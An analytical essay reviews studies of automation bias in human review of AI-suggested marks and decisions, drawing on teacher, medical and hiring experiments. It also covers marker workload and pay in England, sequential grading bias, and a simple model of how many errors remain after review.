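The small difference between the two orders is surprising. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which doctors deferred noticeably more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. It is therefore too early to conclude that the order makes no difference.

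### Advice that fits a stereotype

Research on public decisions gives less support to the idea that people defer to machines automatically. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands on decisions about teachers. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those who believed an algorithm had made the prediction were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed a human expert had.

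That result shows only that people gave the prediction no extra weight for coming from a machine. The prediction may still have influenced them, which would be consistent with anchoring.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Researchers call this selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce the effect. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination.

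If selective adherence carries over to marking, the harm would be hard to detect. A marker who expected little from a student might quickly confirm a low automated mark but check a high one more carefully. Each change she made could be defensible, and students she expected little from would still be disadvantaged as a group. Anonymous marking removes the most obvious cues to a student's identity, but not those in the writing itself.

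The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. One group had no AI, a second had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a third had a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

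The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI. Working alone, they had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, but the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. They did not filter out its bias, even after a warning.

Participants didn't follow the advice very closely, however. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. In the Commission's own account, they "largely ignored AI advice" (EU Policy Lab, 2024). EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Both statements are fair, because people can reject most of what a system recommends while a small influence in the same direction across thousands of decisions still changes who gets the job.

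In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### What time pressure does

Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of time pressure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved performance overall, but in 7% of cases the experts abandoned a correct assessment after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them more serious, because the experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice.

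Estimating a percentage is much like choosing a mark out of 100. If the result carries over to marking, rushed markers might move further towards bad proposed marks without accepting more of them outright. A department that counted only how often its markers changed a proposed mark would miss this effect.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed how they used different forms of AI help. People prone to over-reliance used the help differently from the rest. The researchers also point out that relying on AI can be a sensible way to save time when it is likely to be right. Whether a hurried marker should rely on the software therefore depends partly on whether it marks better than she can in three minutes.

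Using advice well can take longer than working without it. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time. In the eye-tracking study, readers spent a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on those with none. The students in Skitka's experiment did not find the simulator easier with the automated aid, nor did they track the target better. These experiments give a university little reason to cut the time allowed per script as soon as it buys a marking tool, at least if it wants the tool's marks to be properly checked.

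There is much less evidence on how haste affects automation bias than on automation bias in general. Timed tasks in web experiments also don't closely reproduce the conditions of marking a large batch of exam scripts at the end of the week.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says this affects breast screening, where he puts the prevalence of disease at about 0.4%. One plausible reason is that someone who has just seen two hundred healthy images reasonably expects the next one to be healthy, so she stops searching sooner or wants stronger evidence before reporting disease.

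A person checking software is looking for a rare target, the software's mistakes. Better software makes mistakes rarer, so reviewers could become worse at catching those that remain. In laboratory experiments, errors tend to be too common, because researchers plant many to have enough to count. Participants may therefore be more alert than real reviewers, especially after they have found a few errors.

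A trial with a more realistic error rate doesn't entirely fit this account. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Only 12 of these 120 (10%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an error, a far smaller share than the mammography results would suggest. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong independently of the AI.

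A review that catches a smaller share of errors can also be mistaken for one that leaves more students with wrong marks. If software gets 30 marks in 100 wrong and reviewers catch 20 of them, or two-thirds, ten students receive a wrong mark. If better software gets three wrong and reviewers catch one, or a third, two students do. The second arrangement is much better for students, but it is a poor use of reviewers' time, because they read 100 scripts to correct one mark.

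### When people reject good advice

The physicians in the dermatology study missed more correct answers by not taking the model's correct advice than by following its wrong advice. In 171 decisions they had started with a wrong answer while the model was right, and in 61 of these they failed to adopt the correct answer. They lost 17 correct answers by following wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues nevertheless concentrate on the safety risk of misleading citations, which is reasonable in medicine.

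Gaudeul and colleagues similarly found that most of their participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Because they so often didn't, those with AI earned no more than those without it. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is good. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), the same group of physicians trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones.

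*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, which would include marking. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

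These experiments predate the current generation of models, but newer medical trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. However, doctors and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also summarises a review by Wang and colleagues, which found that doctors using language models outperform unaided doctors on average for several diagnostic tasks, but the size of the benefit varies and publication bias remains a serious concern.

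The pooled result makes some sense. A reviewer can improve on a machine only if she can tell which of its answers are wrong, and someone who is worse than the machine at the task will often misjudge this too. On this evidence, human review should add most where markers are clearly better than the software, as they plausibly are with undergraduate essays. For a narrow question with a detailed mark scheme, a reviewer might introduce more errors than she removes, although a university could still want human review for legal reasons or because students expect it.

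### How far this carries over to marking

The experiments differ in how closely they resemble educational tasks, and in how the researchers knew what the right answer was.

| Experiment | What people were checking | Source of the right answer | Closest task in education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Prompts, against gauges and a map | Instruments that were always accurate | Checking added-up marks or an answer key |
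| Dratsch and colleagues | A suggested category for a whole image | A reference category for each image | Confirming a proposed essay mark |
| Taib and colleagues | Marked regions of an image | Known cancers, and follow-up of healthy patients | Reviewing flagged moments in an exam recording |
| Chanda and colleagues | An answer with cited sources | The key to a multiple-choice question | Checking a short-answer mark and its justification |
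| Gaudeul and colleagues | Graded applicants | Applicants' behaviour in a paid task | Selecting students for a course |

An essay mark can't be checked against a gauge or three years of medical follow-up. No later event proves that a 64 should have been a 71, and two competent examiners may disagree about it. A marker who accepts a wrong mark will probably never find out, so she can't learn from the mistake. She can also talk herself into accepting it more easily than a pilot who checks the gauges and sees that they clearly contradict the automated system.

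The software's mistakes also differ from those in the simulator and mammography experiments, which were planted and plainly wrong by the researchers' own reference standard. In the British tests by Corsi and colleagues, disagreements with human markers were common and mostly a matter of degree. Markers of undergraduate essays are therefore unlikely to see so few errors that they grow complacent. They are more likely to miss that a proposed mark of 62 is wrong. The argument about rare errors applies better to short answers and mathematics, where software marks already match those of instructors on nearly every item.

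Markers have some advantages. Unlike a radiologist, who can overlook a small shadow, a marker has the whole answer in front of her and can judge it without help if she has time to read it. She may also have subject knowledge that the software lacks.

The findings on omission errors probably carry over best to systems that send people only a selection of cases, such as exam monitoring and the routing of difficult scripts. Reviewers there rely on the software to decide where to look, much as the mammography readers did. Teachers who see a proposed essay mark can reasonably be expected to move somewhat towards it, but percentages from radiology shouldn't be used to estimate how far. Researchers can measure this effect without knowing the true mark by having comparable teachers mark the same work with and without a suggestion, or with different suggestions, as an experiment with Greek teachers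 did, and comparing the marks.

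## Experiments with teachers who review a suggested mark

In the Greek experiment, every teacher saw a mark that was plainly wrong. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 working teachers, mostly through school email lists and professional forums. Each read one student exercise in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were right. About half the teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh, while the rest saw one with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was generous.

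The researchers also told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI grading system had. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The table shows how far their marks were, on average, from the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points away.

| Suggested mark | Distance, colleague's label | Distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
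|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

### Where the 22% comes from

With the harsh mark, teachers ended up 0.20 points further from the fair mark if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The difference rises to 0.30 (p = 0.003) after adjustment for subject, county and personal characteristics such as age and usual leniency. The 22% in the paper's abstract is this adjusted difference divided by 1.38 points, the average distance from the fair mark under the colleague's label. The raw difference gives about 14%. Adjusting is legitimate in a randomised experiment because it removes chance differences between the groups, but the percentage makes a modest effect sound large, since 0.30 points would be about three marks on a scale of 100.

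Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities, states that the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction". An average distance alone can't show this, because the same average could result from more teachers leaving the suggested 5 unchanged or from most teachers raising it by slightly less.

The label had no significant effect on how teachers treated the generous mark. But the interval includes an effect as large as the one for the harsh mark, so the experiment doesn't establish that teachers treat generous marks from both sources alike. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and generous marks, which is better evidence for the asymmetry than finding a significant effect for one mark but not the other.

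Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned the comparison of labels in advance, registering it in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* with 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. Their public entry doesn't mention harsh and generous marks, although the registry withholds some information. Readers therefore can't confirm from the entry that the researchers also planned the contrast between harsh and generous marks, which became their main finding.

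### The error that teachers left under both labels

The larger problem has little to do with AI, although the summaries concentrate on the label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still finished 1.38 points from the fair mark. They had removed only a little more than half of the three-point error, even with the right and wrong answers listed in front of them. The remaining error was over four times the size of the label effect.

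The experiment can't show how much of the remaining error the suggested marks caused, because nobody marked these exercises without one. Anchoring is the obvious explanation, and Goulas and colleagues write that teachers "anchor strongly" on the suggested mark. But the teachers had earlier marked a different exercise with no suggestion, and the standard deviation of those marks was more than two points. This suggests that some teachers would have missed the fair mark anyway, although the figure mixes several subjects.

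Some teachers may also have disagreed with the researchers about what was fair. In comments at the end of the survey, teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when grading. A teacher who does this might give a weak script a 4 out of kindness. Kindness can't explain leaving a good script at 6, so the harsh case is better evidence that the suggested mark made teachers reluctant to change it.

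Every suggested mark in the experiment was wrong by the same amount, so a teacher who habitually changed whatever mark she was shown would have done fairly well. The experiment did not measure how often teachers change a correct mark to a wrong one, which matters a good deal if most of a tool's marks are right.

### Why the AI label mattered

After entering their mark, the teachers rated the supposed grader's ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and understanding of the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to examine why the label affected the teachers' marks. In the harsh case, they attribute about 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each one separately and the ratings overlap.

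The teachers also gave their ratings after deciding on the mark, so a teacher who had just left a mark low might have rated its source as competent to justify her decision. The researchers therefore call this evidence suggestive.

Their explanation of the harsh result is also hard to follow. They attribute it to the AI's higher perceived competence, yet they report that teachers rated the AI below the human grader for ability in both cases, though by less in the harsh one. A simpler explanation, that strictness made the AI look more competent than it otherwise would, may well be right, but these ratings don't settle it.

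On average, these teachers rated the AI worse than the colleague and were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, which counts against the headline of Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The AI seems to have influenced them even though they didn't much trust it, which is a problem for any training that aims only to make markers more sceptical.

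Monash Business School also reports that younger, better-educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The label effect was significant in each of those groups, and among humanities teachers, but not among their counterparts. This doesn't show that the effect differed significantly between the groups. Goulas and colleagues warn that the intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age, and ask readers to interpret the differences cautiously. This evidence doesn't justify a school choosing its reviewers by age.

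### Trials that include teachers with no suggestion

Two later trials would fill the most important gap. Both are in the American Economic Association's registry, where researchers record their plans before they have results.

*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a plan to recruit about 1,500 school teachers. Each would mark several short pieces of work, some with no suggestion, some with an AI mark, and some with the same mark plus context from the mark scheme and a one-sentence reason. Only some of the AI marks would be accurate, so the trial could test whether an explanation helps teachers recognise the inaccurate ones or just makes them accept more AI marks, accurate or not. The researchers also planned to measure workload and how much teachers' marks differed from each other.

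*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) proposes a larger trial with 3,000 teachers and real handwritten work. A third would mark without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant trained by the researchers to be either fair or harsh. The researchers would also vary the student's name at random to see whether AI help reduces or increases the name's effect on the mark. This question is close to the worry about advice that fits a stereotype.

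Neither entry contains results. The first trial was due to end in January 2026 and the second in July 2026, but in August Monash Business School still described the work on AI and teachers' biases as a future project. Until results appear, these trials provide no evidence of how much a suggested mark changes the mark a teacher would give alone.

### How often graders change what the software proposes

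Studies of graders using working tools are closer to real practice, though most are small. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at an American university. The software, FeedbackWriter, compared each essay with a detailed rubric. For each rubric item, it highlighted the relevant sentences, assessed whether the student had met the requirement, and drafted a comment. It left the score blank for the teaching assistant to fill in.

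The assistants kept 88.7% of the software's judgements and reversed the other 11.3%, or nearly three per essay. Lu and colleagues treat the 88.7% as a measure of agreement between the software and the assistants, but the assistants could see the software's judgements when they made their own. All the assistants interviewed said they formed their own view first, but they may have misremembered, like the pilots in the simulated flights.

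Teachers in other studies were much less willing to keep the software's marks. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes a trial in secondary schools in which many teachers found the AI's scores inconsistent or out of line with their own rubrics, and often ignored or adjusted them. They thought more highly of the written comments, although 42% of those surveyed didn't find the feedback useful and 18% called it incorrect or misleading. In *CoGrader* (2025), 12 university instructors and teaching assistants found a tool's marks for project reports generally acceptable, but considered it crucial to be able to edit them.

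The clarity of the rubric probably explains some of this variation. It is easier to agree on whether an economics essay identifies two products as substitutes than on whether a piece of work deserves 6 or 7. The subject matters too. *When LLMs Help* (2026) found substantial disagreement between a language model and teaching assistants over mathematical proofs, even with a rubric. Teachers' individual habits add more variation. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers et al., 2026) analysed 1,349 AI comments that 117 teachers had edited, and found that the teachers revised them in markedly different ways.

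Reviewers who often change the suggested mark aren't necessarily improving it. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers saw unlabelled scores from a teaching assistant, an AI and a hybrid method for each of ten pieces of design work, and chose the score they agreed with most. They preferred the assistant's score for six pieces, the AI's for four and the hybrid for none. Judged by those preferences, routinely replacing the AI's score with the assistant's would sometimes have made the mark worse.

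### Whether strict or generous errors are easier to catch

The teaching assistants in the economics course noticed that FeedbackWriter tended to be too strict, and several preferred it that way. They looked in the essay for any item the software marked as missing, so they could easily correct a mistake, but they might skip over an item it wrongly marked as satisfied. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that designers who have to choose between a stricter and a more lenient tool should make it stricter.

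This seems to contradict the Greek experiment, where the AI label made teachers' reviews worse when the suggested mark was harsh. A university that followed the advice from the economics course might produce the kind of error that the Greek teachers were slow to correct.

The two results conflict less than they appear to because they involve different comparisons. Goulas and colleagues compared an AI's suggestions with a colleague's, while the assistants compared two kinds of AI mistake. On the second comparison, the Greek averages agree with the assistants' experience. When the suggestion was labelled as an AI's, teachers finished 1.81 points from the fair mark after a generous suggestion and 1.58 after a harsh one. This is weak support, since teachers may just dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10.

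The suggestions also differ in form. "This item is missing" gives a reviewer something to look for, whereas a low total doesn't show where marks were lost. Strict software may therefore be reasonably safe when it works item by item and points to the relevant sentences, but there is less reason to think so when it proposes one mark for the whole essay. Lu and colleagues learned of the assistants' preference from interviews, and didn't plant strict and generous errors to see how many of each the assistants caught.

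### Agreement between graders, and accuracy

The economics teaching assistants scored essays more consistently with FeedbackWriter than without it. That is a benefit if a student's score depends less on who reads the essay. But graders who all see the same software's judgements will tend to agree more even when those judgements are wrong. To check accuracy, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the software. Lu and colleagues measured essay quality with an AI evaluator, partly because the unaided assistants' scores varied so much, so their trial can't show whether the assisted scores were also more accurate.

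Two other studies did measure how well assisted graders performed, and both had encouraging results. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) reports that novice and expert graders both performed better with a language model's support, though the model is now old. In *Enhancing graduate students' evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking*, graduate students working with AI came closer to expert ratings than an AI marking by itself. However, the AI marking by itself had no retrieved reference material, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the students.

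Software can also catch a grader's mistakes. Teaching assistants in the economics trial said that FeedbackWriter flagged errors in students' essays that they had missed. Several assistants who had worked without it realized when they read the final drafts that they had overlooked mistakes in the first drafts. Human exam marks aren't a perfect standard either. When researchers reviewed separate human and AI marking for *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), they revised eleven human grades and seven AI grades.

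### Whether graders save time

The evidence is mixed on whether AI support saves graders time. In the 2024 study of essay scoring, graders worked more efficiently with AI support, and *CoGrader*'s participants felt that the tool made marking faster. In the economics trial, assistants also said that FeedbackWriter saved them time, but they spent about as long on each essay with it as without it.

They gave more feedback in that time, averaging 286 words with the software and 157 without it. Students who received the software-assisted feedback improved their drafts more, by about half a standard deviation, although they did no better on a later test of the same material. This looks like a good use of the software for formative assessment. It would not have cut a university's marking hours, at least if the markers worked as carefully as these assistants appear to have.

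Part of the disagreement is about what counts as time saved. An assistant who no longer has to work out how to phrase comments tactfully may feel much faster but use those minutes to check the software's judgements one by one. Measured times are therefore better evidence than impressions.

### Explanations and highlights

An explanation should help a reviewer find the weak point in a suggested mark, but reading it takes time. For *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, Keulemans, Meller and colleagues showed seven teaching assistants at a Belgian university a prototype that explained its score on each criterion, with links to course material and a graph of the model's confidence. A separate report showed how well its past scores had matched human ones. The teaching assistants had to accept or edit every score. Four worried about the workload, and one said the tool wouldn't save time because "you need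 to read a lot more".

Some assistants were happy to let the AI mark language and referencing. One said of its scores for these, "You can almost blindly accept it." They had assumed that the AI could safely do a task that looked mechanical, and they kept their preference even after the researchers pointed out that its scores had matched human markers' scores less closely on language than on content. The design workshop had only seven participants, so it can't show how common this is, but it suggests that disclosing accuracy figures may not direct markers' attention to where the AI is less reliable.

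Other designs leave out the mark and only help the grader read. In a randomised experiment reported in *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?*, Zeng et al. (2022) highlighted the words that a neural network weighted most heavily. They concluded that the highlights could make human grading easier, but couldn't explain how graders used them.

The University of Zurich tested a grading platform on real exams in 2024. The platform highlighted relevant passages and put answers in a helpful order, while lecturers chose the marks themselves. They particularly liked the highlighting, and four of the five interviewed said they would definitely use such a tool. The university relied on interviews and didn't report any measurement of time saved. It also found that better rubrics and a better workflow helped on their own, so not all of the improvement came from the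 AI.

Software that highlights relevant passages without suggesting a mark gives the marker no number to anchor on, but the highlights can still influence the marker. If the software highlights three relevant passages and misses a fourth, a hurried marker may not give the student credit for the fourth.

### From one script to a marking season

The Greek teachers each reviewed one script, in a survey that took a median of about seven minutes. They had no backlog of marking and no time limit. Goulas and colleagues chose an easy task to isolate the effect of the label. They note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make markers rely more on the software or judge more independently.

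A marker who can't fully correct an obvious error in a quiet survey could plausibly do worse on her hundredth essay, but she would also have some advantages. She may have learned by then that the software is too hard on a certain kind of answer, as the economics assistants learned that theirs was strict. She would also be responsible for real results, while the Greek teachers' marks affected nobody.

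The economics trial comes closest to a marking season, as assistants marked 703 essays with the software over a semester. In the first assignment, they reversed an average of 4.7 of the software's judgements per first draft and 4.4 per final draft. In the second, they reversed only 0.7 and 0.8. Growing complacency could cause such a drop, but the decline would more likely be gradual, and the rate hardly changed within either assignment. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, which they had refined between the two assignments. The assistants also appear to have swapped between working with and without the software, so some of the drop may be due to different people using it.

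Eleven assistants are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but a real exam may have even fewer markers. The Greek result is an average over more than a thousand teachers, each of whom affected one imaginary student. If four markers in a department share the scripts equally, one who tends to leave suggested marks alone affects the results of a quarter of the students. A survey average doesn't show how much markers differ or whether their behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. A department could find out by withholding the suggested mark on a random share of each marker's scripts throughout the marking period.

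## How much time graders have and what a review costs

Teachers who check machine marks already spend hours each week on marking. In the 2024 Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, teachers reported working an average of 41 hours in their last full week of work, as Tushara notes in *S'pore teachers teach and mark less, but work longer*. Marking took 4.6 of those hours, according to *How many hours do teachers work per week?*, an article from the tutoring company Tutero. Australian teachers reported 5.7 hours, but Pearls and Irritations' *Overworked, overburdened, and burning out* points out that some answered just before national tests, when marking is probably heavier than usual. Across the OECD, 40% of teachers say too much marking is a source of stress.

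Teachers have good reason to want software to help. About a third of teachers were using AI for work in 2024, and the OECD reports that a quarter of those used it to assess or mark students' work. Together, these figures imply that roughly one teacher in eleven or twelve did so. Among teachers who used AI, at least half did so in Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, North Macedonia, South Africa, Türkiye and Viet Nam, and 85% did in Uzbekistan. These figures are two years old and have probably risen. They don't show how many of the marks counted towards a final grade, or how carefully the teachers checked them.

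### Hours, scripts and pay in the exam system

Exam boards publish more about marking time than schools do, because they have to recruit markers every year. Ofqual (2025) counted more than 17 million scripts and around 73,000 examiner contracts for England's summer 2025 exams, or about 230 scripts per contract. Ofqual's *L3 Results 2026 Stakeholder Newsletter* (2026) gives similar totals for 2026.

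Job adverts from AQA, an exam board, give a better idea of the time per script. AQA asked examiners of GCSE religious studies, an exam for 16-year-olds, to mark around 190 papers in summer 2026. They would work 15 to 20 hours a week for about a month and earn about £1,000. AQA's *Geography examiner* advert offered similar terms. The last column below is calculated from the adverts, taking a month as four weeks.

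| Exam | Papers per examiner | Implied minutes per paper |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE religious studies | 190 | 19 to 25 |
| GCSE geography | 200 | 18 to 24 |
| A-level geography | 120 | 30 to 40 |
| A-level economics | 90 to 110 | 33 to 53 |

These estimates are too high if the advertised hours also include training or paperwork. The religious studies fee works out at about £5.30 per paper, or £12.50 to £16.70 an hour.

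Examiners are usually paid by the script. Tes, a magazine for teachers, gives approximate fees of £4.87 for a GCSE English literature script, £5.17 for geography and £2.70 for science, and says the fee is the same however much the student wrote. AQA's *Information for examiners and moderators* explains that the exam board pays only for completed scripts, and that some examiners get extra for reaching a quota by a set date. An examiner who slows down to think about a difficult answer therefore earns less per hour. AQA's senior examiners monitor the marking and can stop anyone whose work isn't good enough, which limits how much examiners can gain by rushing. But AQA still pays a stopped examiner for the scripts already marked.

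Other marking programmes in England allow less time. In *National Reference Test 2026*, the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) offered markers £1.80 to £2.50 per script for a yearly test that helps Ofqual track standards. The work took two to three hours a day between 8 and 22 March. At £15 an hour, that rate pays for seven to ten minutes per script. A marker of primary school tests quoted in Schools Week's *It's the same pay for double the work, say SATs markers* had six question segments, with 3,289 scripts for each, at 4p an answer. To earn £15 an hour, this marker would have had to mark each answer in less than ten seconds, which may be enough for a one-word answer. The article is undated and the marker was complaining, so the case shouldn't be taken as typical.

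Most examiners mark after a day's teaching. *Survey of examiners 2022* (Ikurior, Stringer and Keys, 2023) analysed 14,962 responses from about a quarter of England's examiners, and 72% of the respondents were current teachers. Teachers in England worked an average of 48.1 hours a week in 2024, according to SecEd. Adding 15 to 20 hours of marking would bring the total to well over 60, although teaching loads usually fall once exam classes have left.

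Examiners' views are mixed. Fitting examining around other work was challenging for 76% of markers, and 67% found the deadlines challenging. But 68% of all examiners called their workload realistic, and 97% of markers were confident that they marked accurately. Ikurior and colleagues surveyed people who had already signed up for that summer, so they missed anyone who had quit over the workload. Most respondents had last marked in 2019. Markers' confidence is also weak evidence of their accuracy, for the same reason that the simulator pilots' memories were weak evidence.

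There is no comparable public benchmark for university essays, because each university sets its own allowance. At 250 words a minute, a grader needs about eight minutes to read a 2,000-word essay once. A grader allowed 12 minutes therefore has about four left to decide on a mark and write comments. In three minutes, a reviewer could read little more than a third of the essay.

### Marks given late in the pile

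Long marking sessions seem to affect the marks graders give. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied eight years of records from Canvas, a platform American universities use to collect and grade assignments. They removed automatically graded work and other unsuitable records, which left about 4.4 million submissions for their main analysis of grading order. They then compared each submission's score with its position in the grader's queue, controlling for students' previous grades, background and course load.

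Scores fell steadily through the grading queue. Submissions in positions 11 to 20 scored 0.05 standard deviations lower than the first ten, those in positions 31 to 40 scored 0.11 lower, and those in positions 51 to 60 scored 0.21 lower. Georgetown University's *Unintended Consequences of Order of Grading* puts the effect at three to four points out of 100. Comments on later submissions were also more negative and less polite, even after allowing for the score.

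Being late in the queue may not cause the lower score, since weak students often hand work in late and graders may leave confusing submissions until last. To test the first explanation, Pei and colleagues dropped the last tenth of submissions to arrive, which reduced the largest gap only from 0.21 to 0.18.

The study's best evidence comes from comparing grading orders. Canvas lists students by surname, so graders usually reach the Andersons long before the Zhus. Students with surnames late in the alphabet scored slightly lower under this order than when graders worked in a more random one. When some graders started from Z instead, students with early surnames scored lower. Differences between the students are unlikely to explain a gap that reverses with the grading order, though graders who choose to work backwards may be unusual in other ways.

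The size of the surname effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2023 text, Pei and colleagues estimate it at about 0.15 standard deviations for the last group of surnames, but their chart shows about a tenth of that. KQED, an American public broadcaster, reports a gap of 0.6 points out of 100 from a later draft, which is much closer to the chart.

The study doesn't establish that fatigue is the reason. Pei and colleagues offer some support for it, because students graded late made about three more regrade requests per 1,000 submissions. But they took each submission's position from the last time its grade changed. If a grader changed a grade after a complaint, the submission moved to the end of the queue in the data, so the complaint could have caused the late position. This weakens the claim that late marking was less accurate.

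Graders may also need time to work out what good and bad work looks like. In an experiment reported in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022), 240 online workers scored five items, with all 120 possible orders used equally often. The two weakest items got lower scores when they came later, and the best item got a somewhat higher one. People probably avoid extreme scores at first in case something better or worse is still to come. Five items are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment shows that marks can depend on order even without fatigue. Avoiding extreme scores early can't fully explain the Canvas results, though, because scores there fell on average.

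Neither study involved machine marks, so they don't show whether a person reviewing such marks catches fewer errors in the sixtieth script than in the first. A proposed mark might even help by giving the reviewer a steady reference point when her own standard drifts. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024) suggests random order and more graders as remedies. Random order would stop the same students from losing out every time, but only shorter queues would keep other students from being marked late in a long queue instead.

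### What three minutes per script can buy

The following figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose software marks 2,000 scripts and gets 100 of them (5%) wrong. If people marked every script afresh at 12 minutes each, the work would take 400 hours and cost £6,000 at £15 an hour. If they reviewed the machine marks at three minutes each, it would take 100 hours and cost £1,500.

Reviewers can correct a wrong mark, but they can also make a right one wrong. If 100 of 2,000 students have a wrong mark and reviewers correct 60% of those marks, 40 remain. If reviewers also make 1% of the 1,900 right marks wrong, they add 19, so 59 students end up with a wrong mark instead of 100.

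If reviewers rush and catch only 20% of the wrong marks, they miss 80 and still change 19 correct marks to wrong ones. That leaves 99 wrong marks after 100 hours of review, one fewer than with no review.

In general:

remaining errors = N[e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f]

N is the number of scripts, e is the machine's error rate, h is the share of wrong marks that reviewers correct, and f is the share of right marks that they spoil. Without review, there are N × e errors. Review corrects N × e × h of them and adds N × (1 − e) × f new ones, so it reduces errors only if h is greater than f(1 − e)/e. In the example that threshold is 19%, so correcting 20% of wrong marks barely reduces the total number of errors.

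The table varies one or two figures at a time, always with 2,000 scripts and 100 hours of review.

| Case | Machine errors (e) | Caught (h) | Spoiled (f) | Wrong marks before review | Wrong marks after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 5% | 60% | 1% | 100 | 59 |
| Hasty review | 5% | 20% | 1% | 100 | 99 |
| Too many changes | 5% | 60% | 3% | 100 | 97 |
| Weaker software | 20% | 60% | 1% | 400 | 176 |
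| Better software | 1% | 60% | 1% | 20 | 28 |

In the last row, the software is wrong only once in 100 scripts. Reviewers who catch most of its errors can still do more harm than good, because 1,980 marks are already right and only 20 are wrong. Reviewers might change fewer marks once they saw how good the software was, so f could fall too, but it might not fall far enough for review to do more good than harm.

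Marking every script from scratch also produces errors. The careful review leaves 59 wrong marks, or just under 3%. People marking from scratch would need four times as long, and would do better only if they got fewer than 59 wrong. They may be able to do that in mathematics. For essays, where competent markers often disagree, it depends heavily on what counts as a wrong mark.

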